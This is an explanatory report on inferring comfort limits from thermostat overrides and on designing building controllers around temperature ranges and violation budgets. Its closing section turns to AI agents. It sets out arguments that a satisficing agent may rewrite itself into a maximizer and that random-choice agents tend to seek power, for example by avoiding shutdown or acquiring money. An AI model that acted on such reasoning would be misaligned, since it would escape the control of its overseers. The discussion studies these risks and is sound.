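| The equipment | The room stays far from its setpoint, and changing the setting has little effect | The faulty part or control |
| The schedule | Overrides recur at the same hours or on the same days, often near a scheduled change | The times |
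| The goal | Overrides cluster in grid events or energy-saving periods and are rare otherwise | The event's length or depth, the payment, or the goal itself |

An operator should check the equipment first, because a broken heater also produces requests that all go in one direction. This requires recording room temperatures as well as settings. Developers of AI agents need similar records. Users may keep interrupting an agent because a tool it depends on is broken, and a new objective wouldn't repair the tool.

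An operator can tell whether a schedule has the wrong time or the wrong temperature by comparing what people do under different schedules. Suppose someone turns the heating up from 17 to 20 °C at six every weekday evening. If the weekend schedule is 20 °C from the afternoon onwards and the person leaves it alone, the weekday heating starts too late. If the person turns it up to 22 °C at weekends, the 20 °C setpoint is also too low.

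A conflict over goals is harder to detect because grid events usually change the temperature too. The best comparison is between an event and the same time on an ordinary day, with the same indoor temperature and humidity. If a household regularly accepts 26 °C on ordinary afternoons but overrides it during events, the temperature alone can't explain the overrides.

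## Estimating people's limits from their overrides

Once an operator has ruled out faulty equipment, a badly timed schedule and a conflict over goals, overrides can help set the limits of an acceptable range. Suppose an office worker sits through 22 °C on Monday and 23 °C on Tuesday without touching the thermostat, then asks for cooler air at 24.5 °C on Wednesday. Her upper limit is between 23 and 24.5 °C, provided she dressed similarly each day and would have spoken up on any day she felt too warm. Her request doesn't show which temperature she likes best. Even if she turns the dial to 20 °C, she may only be trying to cool the room faster.

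*Humans-in-the-Building* (2024) puts this reasoning into a simple model. Each person has an ideal temperature, T*, and a tolerance, Δ. They send a signal of +1 ("warmer") when the room is below T* − Δ and −1 ("cooler") when it is above T* + Δ. Between those limits the signal is zero, which means only that the ideal is within Δ of the current temperature. An analyst who has seen the room cross both of a person's limits can take the midpoint as the ideal, but this depends on the model's assumption that people tolerate heat and cold equally well.

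Adding up a group's signals can hide discomfort. Suppose two colleagues each tolerate temperatures within 2 °C of their ideal, which is 20 °C for one and 25 °C for the other. At 22.5 °C, the first wants cooler air and the second wants warmer air, so their signals sum to zero, as they would if both were content. *Humans-in-the-Building* therefore also adds up the signals' absolute values, which gives two. *CityLearn v2* (2024), which describes a simulator for testing building energy controls, models the chance of raising a setpoint separately from the chance of lowering it, for each type of occupant.

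Some overrides reflect the limit of a household's budget rather than its comfort. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (2026) points out that research on energy poverty may treat an override as an attempt to contain costs. If a family turns the heating down to 16 °C because of the bill, an analyst who records this as "too hot" will lower the estimated comfort range for people who are already cold.

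### Complaints as crossings

*Predicting the frequency and cost of hot and cold complaints in buildings* (Federspiel, 2000) uses personal limits to predict how many complaints a building will get. In its model, an occupant complains when the room temperature rises above their hot limit or falls below their cold limit. These limits are outside their comfort range, because people often complain only after trying everything else, such as taking off a jacket.

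The model relies on level-crossing theory, the branch of probability that deals with how often a fluctuating quantity passes a given level. If the temperature varies smoothly and follows a bell curve, the standard formula for the rate of upward crossings is:

crossings per hour = (1/2π) × (r/s) × e^(−d²/2s²)

Here d is the gap between the average temperature and the hot limit, s is the standard deviation of that gap, and r is the standard deviation of its hourly rate of change. People's limits also vary, so s can include variation in both the limits and the room temperature.

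Suppose, for example, that the hot limit averages 27 °C and s is 1 °C. Raising the average room temperature from 23.5 to 24.5 °C reduces d from 3.5 to 2.5 °C. The exponential term rises from 0.0022 to 0.044, so complaints of heat become 20 times as frequent. If better controls then reduce s to 0.8 °C without changing r/s, the term falls to 0.0076 and complaints fall by about five-sixths. An operator who receives many complaints of heat may therefore be able to reduce them by making the temperature swing less around the same setpoint.

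Because the model counts crossings, a room that stays too hot all afternoon produces one complaint, while a room that drifts back and forth across the limit produces several. The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of how long people were uncomfortable, but it is more useful for estimating what discomfort costs the maintenance department. Federspiel calculated this cost by multiplying the predicted number of complaints by the time technicians need to respond and by their wages. An operator can compare it with the energy saved by letting rooms get warmer in summer or cooler in winter.

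*Recalibration of the complaint prediction model* (Federspiel, Martin and Yan, 2004) tested the model in six buildings of about 5,600 to 74,000 m². The model's predictions correlated poorly with observed complaints, and it systematically predicted too few complaints of heat. Recalibrating it on the new data raised the correlation to 0.49, which means the predictions account for only about a quarter of the variation in complaints (0.49² = 0.24). The reported p-value of 0.044 implies fewer than twenty data points. A model usually does better on the data used to calibrate it than on new buildings, so even 0.49 may be optimistic.

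In the recalibrated model, unlike the original, complaints of heat increased faster as the average temperature rose than complaints of cold did as it fell, so an operator who set limits at equal distances from the temperature with the fewest complaints would get more complaints at the warm limit than at the cool one. That temperature was lower than in the original model, and lower still when people had just arrived, probably because they had been walking.

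Federspiel and his colleagues could also test the model more directly, because the average temperature in one case rose by 3 °F (1.7 °C). The model predicted 5.3 times as many complaints of heat, but the observed rate was only 2.4 times as high. They attributed the difference to underreporting, which the chief engineer had noticed. That may be right, but underreporting weakens the case for using complaints to find limits. If people report a smaller share of their discomfort when a building gets hotter, the count will understate how much discomfort the hotter setting causes.

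Wang, Federspiel and Arens (2005) found a relationship between complaint rates in a maintenance database and occupants' satisfaction ratings, and took it as support for using complaints to estimate the cost of discomfort. This relationship is a good reason to record complaints, but it doesn't show that they are precise enough to choose between two setpoints half a degree apart.

### A worked count of requests

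In this invented example, an operator keeps an office at each of three temperatures for a month and counts the requests for warmer and cooler air. The last two columns change the assumptions.

| Setpoint | "Warmer" | "Cooler" | Total | Total with "warmer" counted twice | Total including a silent half that feels the cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 °C | 12 | 3 | 15 | 27 | 39 |
| 23.5 °C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
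| 25 °C | 2 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 23 |

Of the three settings, 23.5 °C gives the fewest requests. A parabola through the three totals is lowest at 23.4 °C. That may not be anyone's preferred temperature in the office, since half the requests at 23.5 °C are for more warmth and half are for less.

The same curve gives a range if the operator decides how many requests to tolerate. Allowing 12 a month gives limits of about 22.5 and 24.3 °C. As with the PPD, the width of the range depends on how much dissatisfaction the operator accepts.

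Now suppose a complaint of cold costs twice as much as a complaint of heat, perhaps because people respond by plugging in electric heaters. The best of the three settings is still 23.5 °C, but the lowest point of the curve moves to about 24 °C. If a complaint of cold costs more than three times as much, 25 °C becomes the best of the three.

Ignored thermostats can matter more. Suppose half the thermostats recorded no requests because their users thought the devices didn't work. If these people are like everyone else, the true totals are all double the recorded ones and the best temperature stays the same. But if they sit along a cold north wall, they might have asked for warmth 24, 14 and 4 times at the three settings, and for cooler air 0, 1 and 3 times. The last column adds these missing requests to the recorded ones. Now 25 °C has the fewest requests, and the lowest point of the curve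 is at 24.5 °C, more than a degree above the operator's estimate.

One month at each setting is also too short, because with counts this small, chance would often produce a gap as large as the one between 15 and 10. The direction of the requests is more informative. If people were equally likely to ask for warmer and cooler air, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 4% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 14 to 2 about 0.4% of the time. The operator can be fairly confident that 22 °C is too cool and 25 °C too warm for most people who make requests, but not that 23.5 °C is better than 23 or 24 °C.

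That calculation assumes that each request comes from a different person. In the university building that *Genie* describes, one zone recorded 816 setpoint changes because two people in a shared office wanted different temperatures and changed the setting several times a day. Counting requests would have given those two more weight than dozens of their colleagues.

The example also assumes that people spend equal time at each temperature, which isn't true of ordinary logs. Federspiel warned in his 1998 study that few complaints at an extreme temperature may only mean that rooms rarely got that hot or cold. He used one bell curve for the temperatures at which people complained of heat and another for those at which they complained of cold, and took the point where the curves crossed as the "neutral" temperature. He estimated it at 23.1 to 24.3 °C, depending on season and sex. Both curves have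 the same total area, so this method ignores that complaints of heat were more common. It also ignores how many hours people spent at each temperature. The crossing point is a reasonable first guess at a setpoint, but it may not be the temperature with the fewest complaints.

### What silence can mean

People who leave a setting alone may like it, or they may find it tolerable and not worth the effort of changing. In *Testing the Effect of Defaults on the Thermostat Settings of OECD Employees*, Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013) randomly changed the default thermostat settings in an OECD office building in winter and recorded what employees chose over six weeks. Lowering the default by 1 °C lowered the chosen setting by 0.38 °C on average. They attributed 65% of this shift, or about 0.25 °C, to the occupants' behaviour.

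Cutting the default thermostat setting by 2 °C lowered the temperatures employees chose by less than cutting it by 1 °C did. If each employee had always set a fixed favourite temperature, the default would have made no difference. One explanation Brown and colleagues considered is that people don't notice changes within a certain range, but act once the temperature leaves it. A small cut would then keep many people inside their range, while a larger one would push more of them out and prompt them to turn the heating back up. Trying cuts of different sizes can therefore show more about people's limits than watching one setting for a long time.

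People may also stay silent because they don't know they have a choice. Nelson-Poteet (2025), in *Nudgeable, to a Degree*, studied 566 rooms in University of Delaware dormitories, where residents could adjust the temperature setting by up to ±3 °F (1.7 °C). All the settings started at zero. In some rooms, the university then repeatedly reset the thermostat to a cooler default, without telling the residents, until the default reached −3 °F. By the fourth week, these rooms averaged about −2.9 °F, while rooms without resets had drifted to −1.7 °F. Two weeks after the resets ended, the two groups still differed by almost 1 °F or more.

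In 188 of the rooms, nobody changed the setting during the four-week experiment. A survey afterwards drew 235 responses, from about a fifth of the residents. Of these, 24% had not known how to adjust their thermostat. On another question, 27% said they believed their thermostat didn't work properly and 45% weren't sure, although inspections of every room found no broken thermostats. More than half thought of the default as the recommended temperature, and about 83% would have adjusted the temperature more often if it had been easier. These figures cover only the residents who responded, but they are enough to show that leaving a thermostat alone doesn't necessarily mean preferring its setting.

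The thermostat setting can also overstate what silent people accepted. At the −3 °F setting, the heating would not start until a room fell to 69 °F (20.6 °C). But in the fourth week the rooms with resets averaged about 71.6 °F (22 °C), because they cooled below that slowly or not at all. Most residents never experienced the lowest temperature their setting allowed, so their silence is weak evidence that they would have accepted it.

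In the building *Genie* describes, 81% of the office zones had fewer than five thermostat interactions a month. Yet the occupants who answered a survey rated their comfort with the ordinary thermostats at 2.9 out of 5. Some didn't have a thermostat in their own office or didn't know where it was. One thought the thermostat had never done anything, and another taped a folder to the ceiling to block the cold air. Thermostat logs would not show workarounds like the folder. The survey had only 32 respondents, all from a computer science building.

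In that building, the manager had widened the range of the most heavily used thermostats beyond the usual 1 °F either way. People may use a control more when it has a noticeable effect. But the manager had widened these ranges in response to complaints, so the occupants may have been less comfortable to begin with. In either case, the number of thermostat changes would not be a fair way to compare comfort between offices.

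The surveys that Pathak and colleagues sent at random times are a better way to study periods without overrides, because they also reached people who had left the thermostat alone. Some of those people had been too hot or too cold and had dealt with it in other ways. The actions they linked to thermal discomfort included 25 changes of clothing and six uses of a fan, which would not appear in the thermostat log.

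*Nudges for People Who Think* (Ostrovksy, Szollosi and Szanto, 2026) reported that defaults ranging from 14 to 32 °C had no systematic effect on the hypothetical thermostat settings participants chose. They relied mainly on comfort and cost, and were often suspicious of the default, especially when it was extreme. Giving a reason for the default barely changed their choices.

This result can be reconciled with the dormitory and OECD experiments because its participants had to choose a setting. They couldn't leave the default alone because they assumed the thermostat was broken or decided it wasn't worth getting up. In the dormitories, Nelson-Poteet found that residents kept the default mainly because changing it took effort, they were concerned about other people's comfort, and they didn't know how the thermostats worked. The hypothetical experiment suggests that people have fairly stable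 preferences when asked, and the field experiments show that those preferences don't always show up in a thermostat log. An extreme default is also unlikely to reveal a limit clearly, because some people may override it out of distrust.

### Settings that nobody wants the room to reach

A setting that someone chose deliberately can still be misleading. *The effect of adjusting the heating thermostat by one degree* (Curtis, Alvero-Taus and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 9,170 Irish homes between December 2020 and April 2021. In 16.3% of them, the average setpoint while the heating was on was 28 °C or higher. Taken literally, the settings mean that the median household wanted 23 to 24 °C in the middle of winter, and that one in six wanted its rooms as warm as a hot summer day.

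The heating times suggest another explanation. Homes set to 28 °C or more had the heating on for an average of 288 minutes a day, almost the same as the 293 minutes in homes set to 22 to 23 °C. Rooms in the hottest-set homes appear to have averaged 11.5 °C below the setpoint. These households probably turned the dial up to start the boiler, then turned it down or switched the heating off when they were warm enough. Curtis and colleagues say that more than half of all the homes arguably don't use the setpoint to control their heating.

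For such a household, the useful evidence is the room temperature when someone switches the heating off. Even that is uncertain, because people also switch it off when they go out or go to bed. Copying the setpoint would be much worse, because the residents choose 28 °C only to turn the heating on. An automatic system would treat it as a target and keep heating after they would have stopped.

### Checks before changing a range

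Before moving a limit, an operator should match each request to the room temperature at the time and count how many hours people spent at each temperature. Five requests in 10 occupied hours at 26 °C are a much stronger warning than ten requests in 200 occupied hours at 23.5 °C. The operator should also count each person's requests for warmer and cooler air separately, so that one dispute over a shared thermostat doesn't set the range for a whole building.

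The operator should also check whether people who made no requests could have made one. They can ask a sample of these people to change the setting, then see whether they know how and whether the room responds. If a room fails this test, the operator should not assume its occupants are satisfied. When someone turns a dial as far as it goes, they may have wanted a bigger change than the thermostat allowed. Complaints in the maintenance log should be counted too. Nelson-Poteet had to abandon a warm-weather pilot after a week because so many students complained to the facilities department.

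Short surveys at random times can then show whether people who make no requests are comfortable. The surveys should cover jackets, fans and heaters as well as the temperature, because someone who is coping may not think they have a complaint.

If the evidence still supports a new limit, the operator should try it in some of the rooms first and later swap them with the rest, so that a change in the weather isn't mistaken for an effect of the new range. Before the trial starts, the operator should decide how heavily to weigh hot complaints against cold ones and how many requests would end the trial. If requests fall while the random surveys show more discomfort, people have probably stopped reporting problems, and the operator should restore the old limit.

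## What a controller does with the range it is given

Where a controller keeps the room within its temperature range depends on what else it minimizes, usually energy. A controller that minimizes energy within 20–24 °C in winter heats the room only to 20 °C, because a warmer room loses more heat through its walls and windows. When it is 0 °C outside, a room at 20 °C loses about 9% less heat than one at 22 °C.

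A controller that keeps an office at the cool edge of the comfort zone all winter gives everyone the worst condition the range permits. The worst case, in which 10% of occupants are dissatisfied, becomes normal. Because it is always the cool edge, the same people are uncomfortable for months.

The operator can avoid this by adding a loss that grows with distance from the middle of the range, as Taguchi recommended. Suppose each extra degree of heating takes one unit of energy and the added loss is 0.5 × (T − 22)². The sum of energy and loss is lowest at 21 °C, where the extra energy needed to warm the room slightly would equal the gain in comfort. But the operator has to decide how much energy a given gain in comfort is worth, which a plain range doesn't require.

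### Rooms that settle near the limit

Designers of building controllers expect a controller to hold a room at the edge of its range. *Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives* (2026) uses an ordinary thermostat for comparison and keeps it at the "least-cost temperature within the occupied comfort range", 21 °C. The edge isn't always cheapest, though, because when electricity prices vary, a controller can save money by cooling a room further just before a price spike.

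Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, tested the effect in an occupied Swiss house. They used model predictive control, which uses a model of the building to plan several hours ahead, carries out the first step, and then replans from new measurements. The lower limit was 21.5 °C, or one to two degrees less in sunshine. Under the heat pump's own controller, the operative temperature averaged 22.1 °C. In six runs with predictive control, it averaged between 21.3 and 21.7 °C, although the average outdoor temperature ranged from about 5 to 13 °C. The runs lasted only two to six days each, but all the averages were within 0.2 °C of the 21.5 °C limit.

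A controller can also drift to the side of a single target that uses less energy. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes two controllers that each ran for about a month in an occupied house in Indiana. One used predictive control, and the other used reinforcement learning, in which a controller adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher reward. Both weighed energy use against departures from the residents' preferred temperature, which averaged 19.5 °C. The house averaged 19.9 °C with its usual settings, 19.1 °C with predictive control and 18.3 °C with reinforcement learning. The predicted share of dissatisfied people rose from 7.3% with the usual settings to 9.9% with predictive control and 13.5% with reinforcement learning.

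Predictive control saved 18.1% of the energy and reinforcement learning saved 20.9%, compared with the usual settings at the same outdoor temperature. After Mulayim and colleagues also accounted for the indoor temperature, the savings fell to 11.3% and 8.0%. The first two estimates are imprecise, but a large part of the savings probably came from keeping the house colder. The residents reported discomfort three times under reinforcement learning. Two of those times, the house was at 18 °C, the temperature they had said they preferred at that hour.

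### How far inside the limit to aim

Real rooms don't stay exactly where a controller aims. Suppose the temperature varies around the aim in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. A controller that aims at 20.0 °C leaves the room below the limit half the time. To keep violations to 5% of the time, it has to aim 1.645 standard deviations above the limit:

20 + 1.645 × 0.5 = 20.8 °C

To keep the time below the limit to 1%, the controller has to aim for about 21.2 °C. Raising the aim from 20.0 to 20.8 °C cuts the time below the limit by a factor of ten. It cuts degree-hours, which multiply the time outside the range by the number of degrees outside it, by a factor of 19, because the remaining dips are also shallower.

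Steadier control lets the controller aim closer to the lower limit. If better equipment halves the standard deviation of the room temperature to 0.25 °C, the controller can aim for 20.4 °C and still keep the room below the limit only 5% of the time. A controller that minimizes energy use then runs the room 0.4 °C colder than before, so the occupants of a better-controlled building may be less comfortable on average.

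Many margins are rules of thumb. *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2024) describes three simulated buildings with a lower limit of 21 °C during occupied hours. Their default setpoints are 21.2 °C in a house and 22 °C in a school and an office, to allow for oscillation. Shi and Jones calculated their margins instead. They compared the model's forecasts with several days of measurements that they had not used to fit it. For each step ahead, they found the error that 98% of the forecasts did not exceed, and the controller planned to stay at least that far inside the limits.

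A margin reduces violations but doesn't limit how large the remaining ones can be. In *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (2026), a simulated controller had to keep empty rooms at 5 °C or above to prevent frost, and aimed for 5.5 °C. In the coldest scenario, rooms were still below 5 °C for 0.8% of the time, and one fell to 1.6 °C.

The margin also has to cover the difference in temperature between the sensor and the places where people sit. In *Mind the gap! The role of ICT in office heating & comfort*, Tyler, Bates and colleagues put their own sensors in 17 offices of a British building for almost a year. The building's management system measured indoor temperature in a large north-facing room on the ground floor, but offices on the south side were noticeably warmer than those on the north. If the coldest desk is one degree colder than the sensor, a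 controller that aims at 20.8 °C leaves that desk at 19.8 °C.

### Three ways to write the range into a controller

A designer can combine the range with an energy goal by treating the range as a hard constraint, a penalty or a budget. Let e be the energy used in one time step and c the number of degrees the room is outside the range.

With a hard constraint, the controller minimizes total energy subject to c = 0 at every step, so nobody has to decide how much energy a given amount of discomfort is worth. But on some days no action satisfies the constraint, perhaps because someone left a window open or the sun overheated a building without cooling. So the designer also needs a fallback rule, such as getting as close to the range as possible first and saving energy second.

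With a penalty, the controller minimizes the total of e + w·c, where the weight w is the price of being one degree outside the range for one step. This problem always has a solution, but the result depends on w. Suppose it costs 2 cents to keep the room one degree warmer for an hour. The controller will hold the limit if the penalty is 3 cents per degree-hour, but let the room get cold if it is 1 cent. Economists call the 2 cents the shadow price of the limit.

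In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply behaviour changes around the shadow price. They ran predictive control in simulated commercial buildings and scored it on comfort, energy cost and carbon emissions. A weight of 10,000 matched the hard constraint's score to within 0.2%. At 3,000, energy and carbon fell by 3%, but the comfort loss was six times as high. At 1,000, the controller practically abandoned the range, and its score was nearly 17 times as bad.

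The right weight also varied between buildings. The weight of 10,000 did 3.9% worse on average than the hard constraint on 48 buildings that Chen and colleagues had not used to choose the weight. It did 11.6% worse in Phoenix but no worse in Atlanta. A designer can avoid this by choosing a very large weight, but the penalty then works like the hard constraint. The penalty is the better choice when comfort is worth less than the cost of staying within the range.

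A budget permits a certain total of violations. Researchers usually write it as a constrained Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions with a limit on some expected total:

minimize E(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, the rule that turns measurements into heating and cooling. E(π) is the total energy the policy is expected to use, C(π) is the expected total of violations, in degree-hours, and d is the budget. To solve the problem, a training program combines the goal and the limit in one expression, the Lagrangian:

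L(π, λ) = E(π) + λ · (C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ, which can't be negative, is the price of one degree-hour of violation. The program adjusts the policy to make L smaller and, in between, updates the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (C(π) − d))

The step size η sets how fast the weight λ changes. If the budget is 10 degree-hours, the policy is expected to use 16, and η is 0.05, then λ rises by 0.3. Once violations fall below the budget, λ falls. The program therefore searches for the weight a designer would otherwise have to guess. But the budget applies only to an average, so a policy can meet it and still use the whole allowance on one very cold night.

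Adjusting the penalty's weight can also help a controller learn. In further tests by Chen and colleagues, a reinforcement learner with a fixed penalty never learned to keep rooms within the range, even though the weight was about four times the shadow price. They suspect that one reward shared by every room gave too weak a signal. On a competition's hidden test buildings, where lower scores are better, this learner scored 0.059, one with an adjustable multiplier scored 0.035, and predictive control with a hard constraint scored 0.012. Chen and colleagues write that developers can treat other requirements in the same ways, including the requirement that a language model's responses be harmless.

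### What strictness costs

Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, compared penalties with hard constraints in a simulated house in Brussels. These are averages over three two-week test periods outside summer, with a penalty weight of 2:

| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violations (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
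| Predictive control, penalty | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| Predictive control, hard constraint | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, hard constraint | 2.81 | 7.5 |

Both predictive controllers used less energy than the ordinary one and kept the house within its range far better. The ordinary controller had no forecast of when the range would narrow for the occupants' return, and half of its violations came within two hours of a scheduled change.

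Removing the last few violations took a lot of energy. At low penalty weights, avoiding one degree-hour of violation took less than 0.6 kWh for the whole 192 m² house. Going from the penalty to the hard constraint took about 13 kWh per degree-hour avoided with predictive control, and more with reinforcement learning.

Even the controllers with hard constraints broke the limits. Some violations were unavoidable because the house had no cooling and sometimes started a test outside its range. For the reinforcement learners, Liebeskind and colleagues had written the hard constraint as a violation budget of zero. Since expected violations were always above zero, the multiplier that weights them rose in every run until it reached its cap of 100. This apparently strict specification therefore still depended on a weight chosen by the designers.

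Shi and Jones used a budget above zero in a simulation of the same house. Their controller keeps a running total, adding an allowance at each step and subtracting any violation. While the total is positive, the controller can let the temperature be up to 1 °C outside the range. When the total is negative, the controller goes back to keeping the temperature within the range, with its safety margins.

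The controller used almost the whole allowance. Violations over two weeks came to 26.6 degree-hours with a budget equivalent to 26.9, and 66.7 with a budget of 67.2. The house's default controller had only about 9.7. If violations save energy, a controller can settle at the edge of a violation budget, just as it settles at the edge of a temperature range. Someone who allows an AI agent a 5% error rate should expect about 5% if avoiding errors takes effort.

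With a budget of 6.7 degree-hours, the controller used 31.9% less energy than the default controller and had fewer violations. Increasing the budget tenfold raised the saving only to 35.7%. Part of the saving came from unoccupied hours, when the default controller aimed for 20.5 °C although the range extended down to 16 °C.

Most evidence of this kind comes from simulations. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review in which only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had used a real building. Headline results can also combine figures from different controllers. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) reports 67% fewer comfort violations and 27.6% energy savings, but a different controller achieved each.

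A test in one part of a building can exaggerate savings as well. In an example from *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026), a controller lowered the temperature in one zone and cut its heating cost by $1.83. Heat then flowed in from the zone next door, raising that zone's heating cost by $1.21, so the two zones together saved only about a third of the $1.83.

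### Adding up the time outside the range

An inspector who judges a building over a whole season has to turn thousands of readings into a verdict. The simplest measure is the share of occupied hours outside the range. Degree-hours also count how far outside the room was. In these invented examples, an office has 800 occupied hours in a summer, or 100 eight-hour days:

| What happens | Hours outside | Share of hours | Degree-hours |
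|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling fails for two days, 5 °C too hot | 16 | 2% | 80 |
| First 48 minutes of every day, 1 °C too hot | 80 | 10% | 80 |
| Ten whole days in a row, 1 °C too hot | 80 | 10% | 80 |

A rule that permits 3% of hours outside the range passes the office with the two-day failure, the only one that became dangerously hot. All three offices score the same on degree-hours. Neither measure distinguishes a brief nuisance every morning from two working weeks of constant discomfort.

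British engineers use several tests together to judge overheating. According to Tyler and colleagues, a building once counted as overheating when it reached 28 °C. The later guidance, TM52, sets an upper limit that follows the outdoor temperature, and applies three tests. From May to September, a room may be 1 °C or more above the limit for at most 3% of occupied hours. It may accumulate at most six degree-hours above the limit in any one day, and it may never be more than 4 °C above the limit. The two-day failure breaks the daily limit and the 4 °C limit. The ten hot days also break the daily limit, with eight degree-hours each, but the warm mornings break only the 3% rule.

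The choice of measure matters more when a controller optimizes against it. If only the share of hours outside the range counts, a room that is already slightly too hot can get much hotter without raising that share. A controller with a 3% allowance could save the most energy by switching the cooling off for the 24 hottest hours of the summer. *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* limits the share of time outside the range. Shi and Jones switched to degree-hours because the share doesn't distinguish small violations from large ones.

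Averages over long periods can hide violations concentrated in a short time. In *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026), violations of a 27 °C limit peaked in May, June and September, and one controller violated the limit 8.89% of the time in September. A building with that rate in one month and no violations in the other eleven would have an annual rate of about 0.7%.

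### Japan's 28 °C offices

In June 2005, Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi urged Japanese businessmen to go without jackets and ties and called for thermostats set no cooler than 28 °C, as Boehland (2005) reported in *Japan Dresses Down to Save Energy*. The campaign became known as Cool Biz. Two Japanese regulations, on office hygiene and on building management, already set a range of 17 to 28 °C for indoor temperatures. Since 28 °C was already the legal maximum, following the campaign's minimum as well reduced an 11-degree range to a single setpoint when the cooling was on.

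The legal limit may not be the only source of the number. Yuriko Koike, who launched Cool Biz as environment minister, explained the number in 2017 as governor of Tokyo. Her slide, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *クールビズのコンセプト* (2017) ("The concept of Cool Biz"), lists the two legal ranges. It also gives a separate calculation based on the 26 °C average for offices in a survey of companies and the 2 °C difference that an open collar makes.

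Officials used the 28 °C limit as a target. The Japanese government's energy-saving measures for summer 2010, *夏季の省エネルギー対策について*, called for rooms to be kept strictly at 28 °C during cooling. The Tokyo Fire Department's notice to visitors, *「夏のライフスタイル」実践中* (2023), announces cooling to 28 °C and says the law requires 28 °C or below.

Aiming at the legal limit of 28 °C leaves no margin. With the same random variation of 0.5 °C, an office would be above the limit half the time, and it would have to aim at 27.2 °C to keep violations to 5%. Koike acknowledges in a slide that the room temperature can differ from the setting because of crowding and photocopiers. *the un cool biz*, a 2009 editorial in The Japan Times, likewise objected that 28 °C on the thermostat is not always 28 °C on the skin.

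Fanger's formula predicts that about 29% of lightly dressed people in still air at 60% humidity would be dissatisfied at 28 °C. Fans and lighter clothes would reduce that share. In a government-funded study of 28 °C offices, *28℃オフィスにおける生産性・着衣・省エネルギー・室内環境に関する研究*, Tanabe (田邉) tested people at 25.5 and 28.5 °C with more and less ventilation. More of them were dissatisfied with the air when it was hot and poorly ventilated, and people who were less satisfied with their surroundings gave fewer correct answers on the tasks.

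During the 2011 power shortage, the government again strongly recommended 28 °C, but said companies could voluntarily exceed the legal limit and go to 29 °C if they took precautions against heatstroke (Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, *夏期の電力需給対策について*, 2011). By 2017, top officials were arguing over whether 28 °C was too warm, but the environment minister stood by it (The Japan Times, 2017).

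## AI agents designed to reach a range: theory and objections

A heating controller has only a few ways to keep an office between 20 and 24 °C. An AI agent that can write code, spend money and send messages may have thousands of plans that lead to the same acceptable result, and some of them may cause harm that the range doesn't cover. The agent therefore needs a rule for choosing among those plans as well as a range of acceptable results.

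### Any plan above a threshold

A threshold satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a set level, as Simon's house seller accepts any offer that reaches the asking price. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes an agent that scores one point per paperclip and has a threshold of 9. Once it is 90% sure of having made ten paperclips, its expected score is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it has no reason to make more or recount them.

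Armstrong objects that nothing stops this agent from turning itself into a maximizer. A maximizer always makes the best available decision, so its expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's in the same position. If any plan reaches the threshold, becoming a maximizer normally reaches it too. For an agent that can edit its own code, that may also be the easiest plan to find.

Several readers replied that a satisficer already above its threshold gains nothing by becoming a maximizer. They are right that the argument shows only that the change is permitted, which is less than the title claims. But one reader, BruceyB, found a case in which a satisficer has a reason to change. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and it gets 10 if it refuses. A satisficer would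 accept the 9, so its expected score before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below its threshold. A maximizer would refuse the 9, so its expected score is (8 + 10)/2 = 9. The satisficer can therefore reach its threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximizer or committing in advance to play like one.

A threshold on the expected score also allows absurd gambles. A 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected score of 10, which passes, although the agent will almost certainly make none. A designer can prevent this by capping each outcome's score at 9 before averaging, which reduces the gamble's expected score to almost zero.

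The designer still has to specify how the agent chooses among acceptable plans. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) shows how choosing at random can protect against a faulty score. Its agent visits every state it can reach, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. Suppose the observed rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 1% of the states are corrupt, with a high observed reward but a true reward of 0. With a threshold of 0.9, a tenth of the states qualify. At most one in ten of those is corrupt, so the true reward averages at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With a threshold of 0.99, only 1% of the states qualify, and all of them could be corrupt. The best threshold is 1 minus the square root of the corrupt share, which is 0.9 here.

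Random choice is less reassuring when most of the acceptable plans have the same bad side effect. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) argues that even agents that don't maximize anything can tend to keep their options open. In its example, Pac-Man dies if he goes left, which is one final outcome, and can reach two others if he goes right. If a designer assigns values to the three outcomes at random, and Pac-Man picks at random among those that are good enough, each outcome is equally likely, so he goes right two-thirds of the time. With a thousand outcomes on the right, he would go right 99.9% of the time. For a real agent, "going right" could mean avoiding shutdown or acquiring money, because both are compatible with many different goals.

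### Maximizing the chance of being in range

A designer could make the range itself the goal. If the goal is to make 100 paperclips, the agent scores 1 if there are exactly 100 and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is the probability of success. The agent gains nothing from a 101st paperclip, but it can still raise its expected score by becoming more certain that there are 100.

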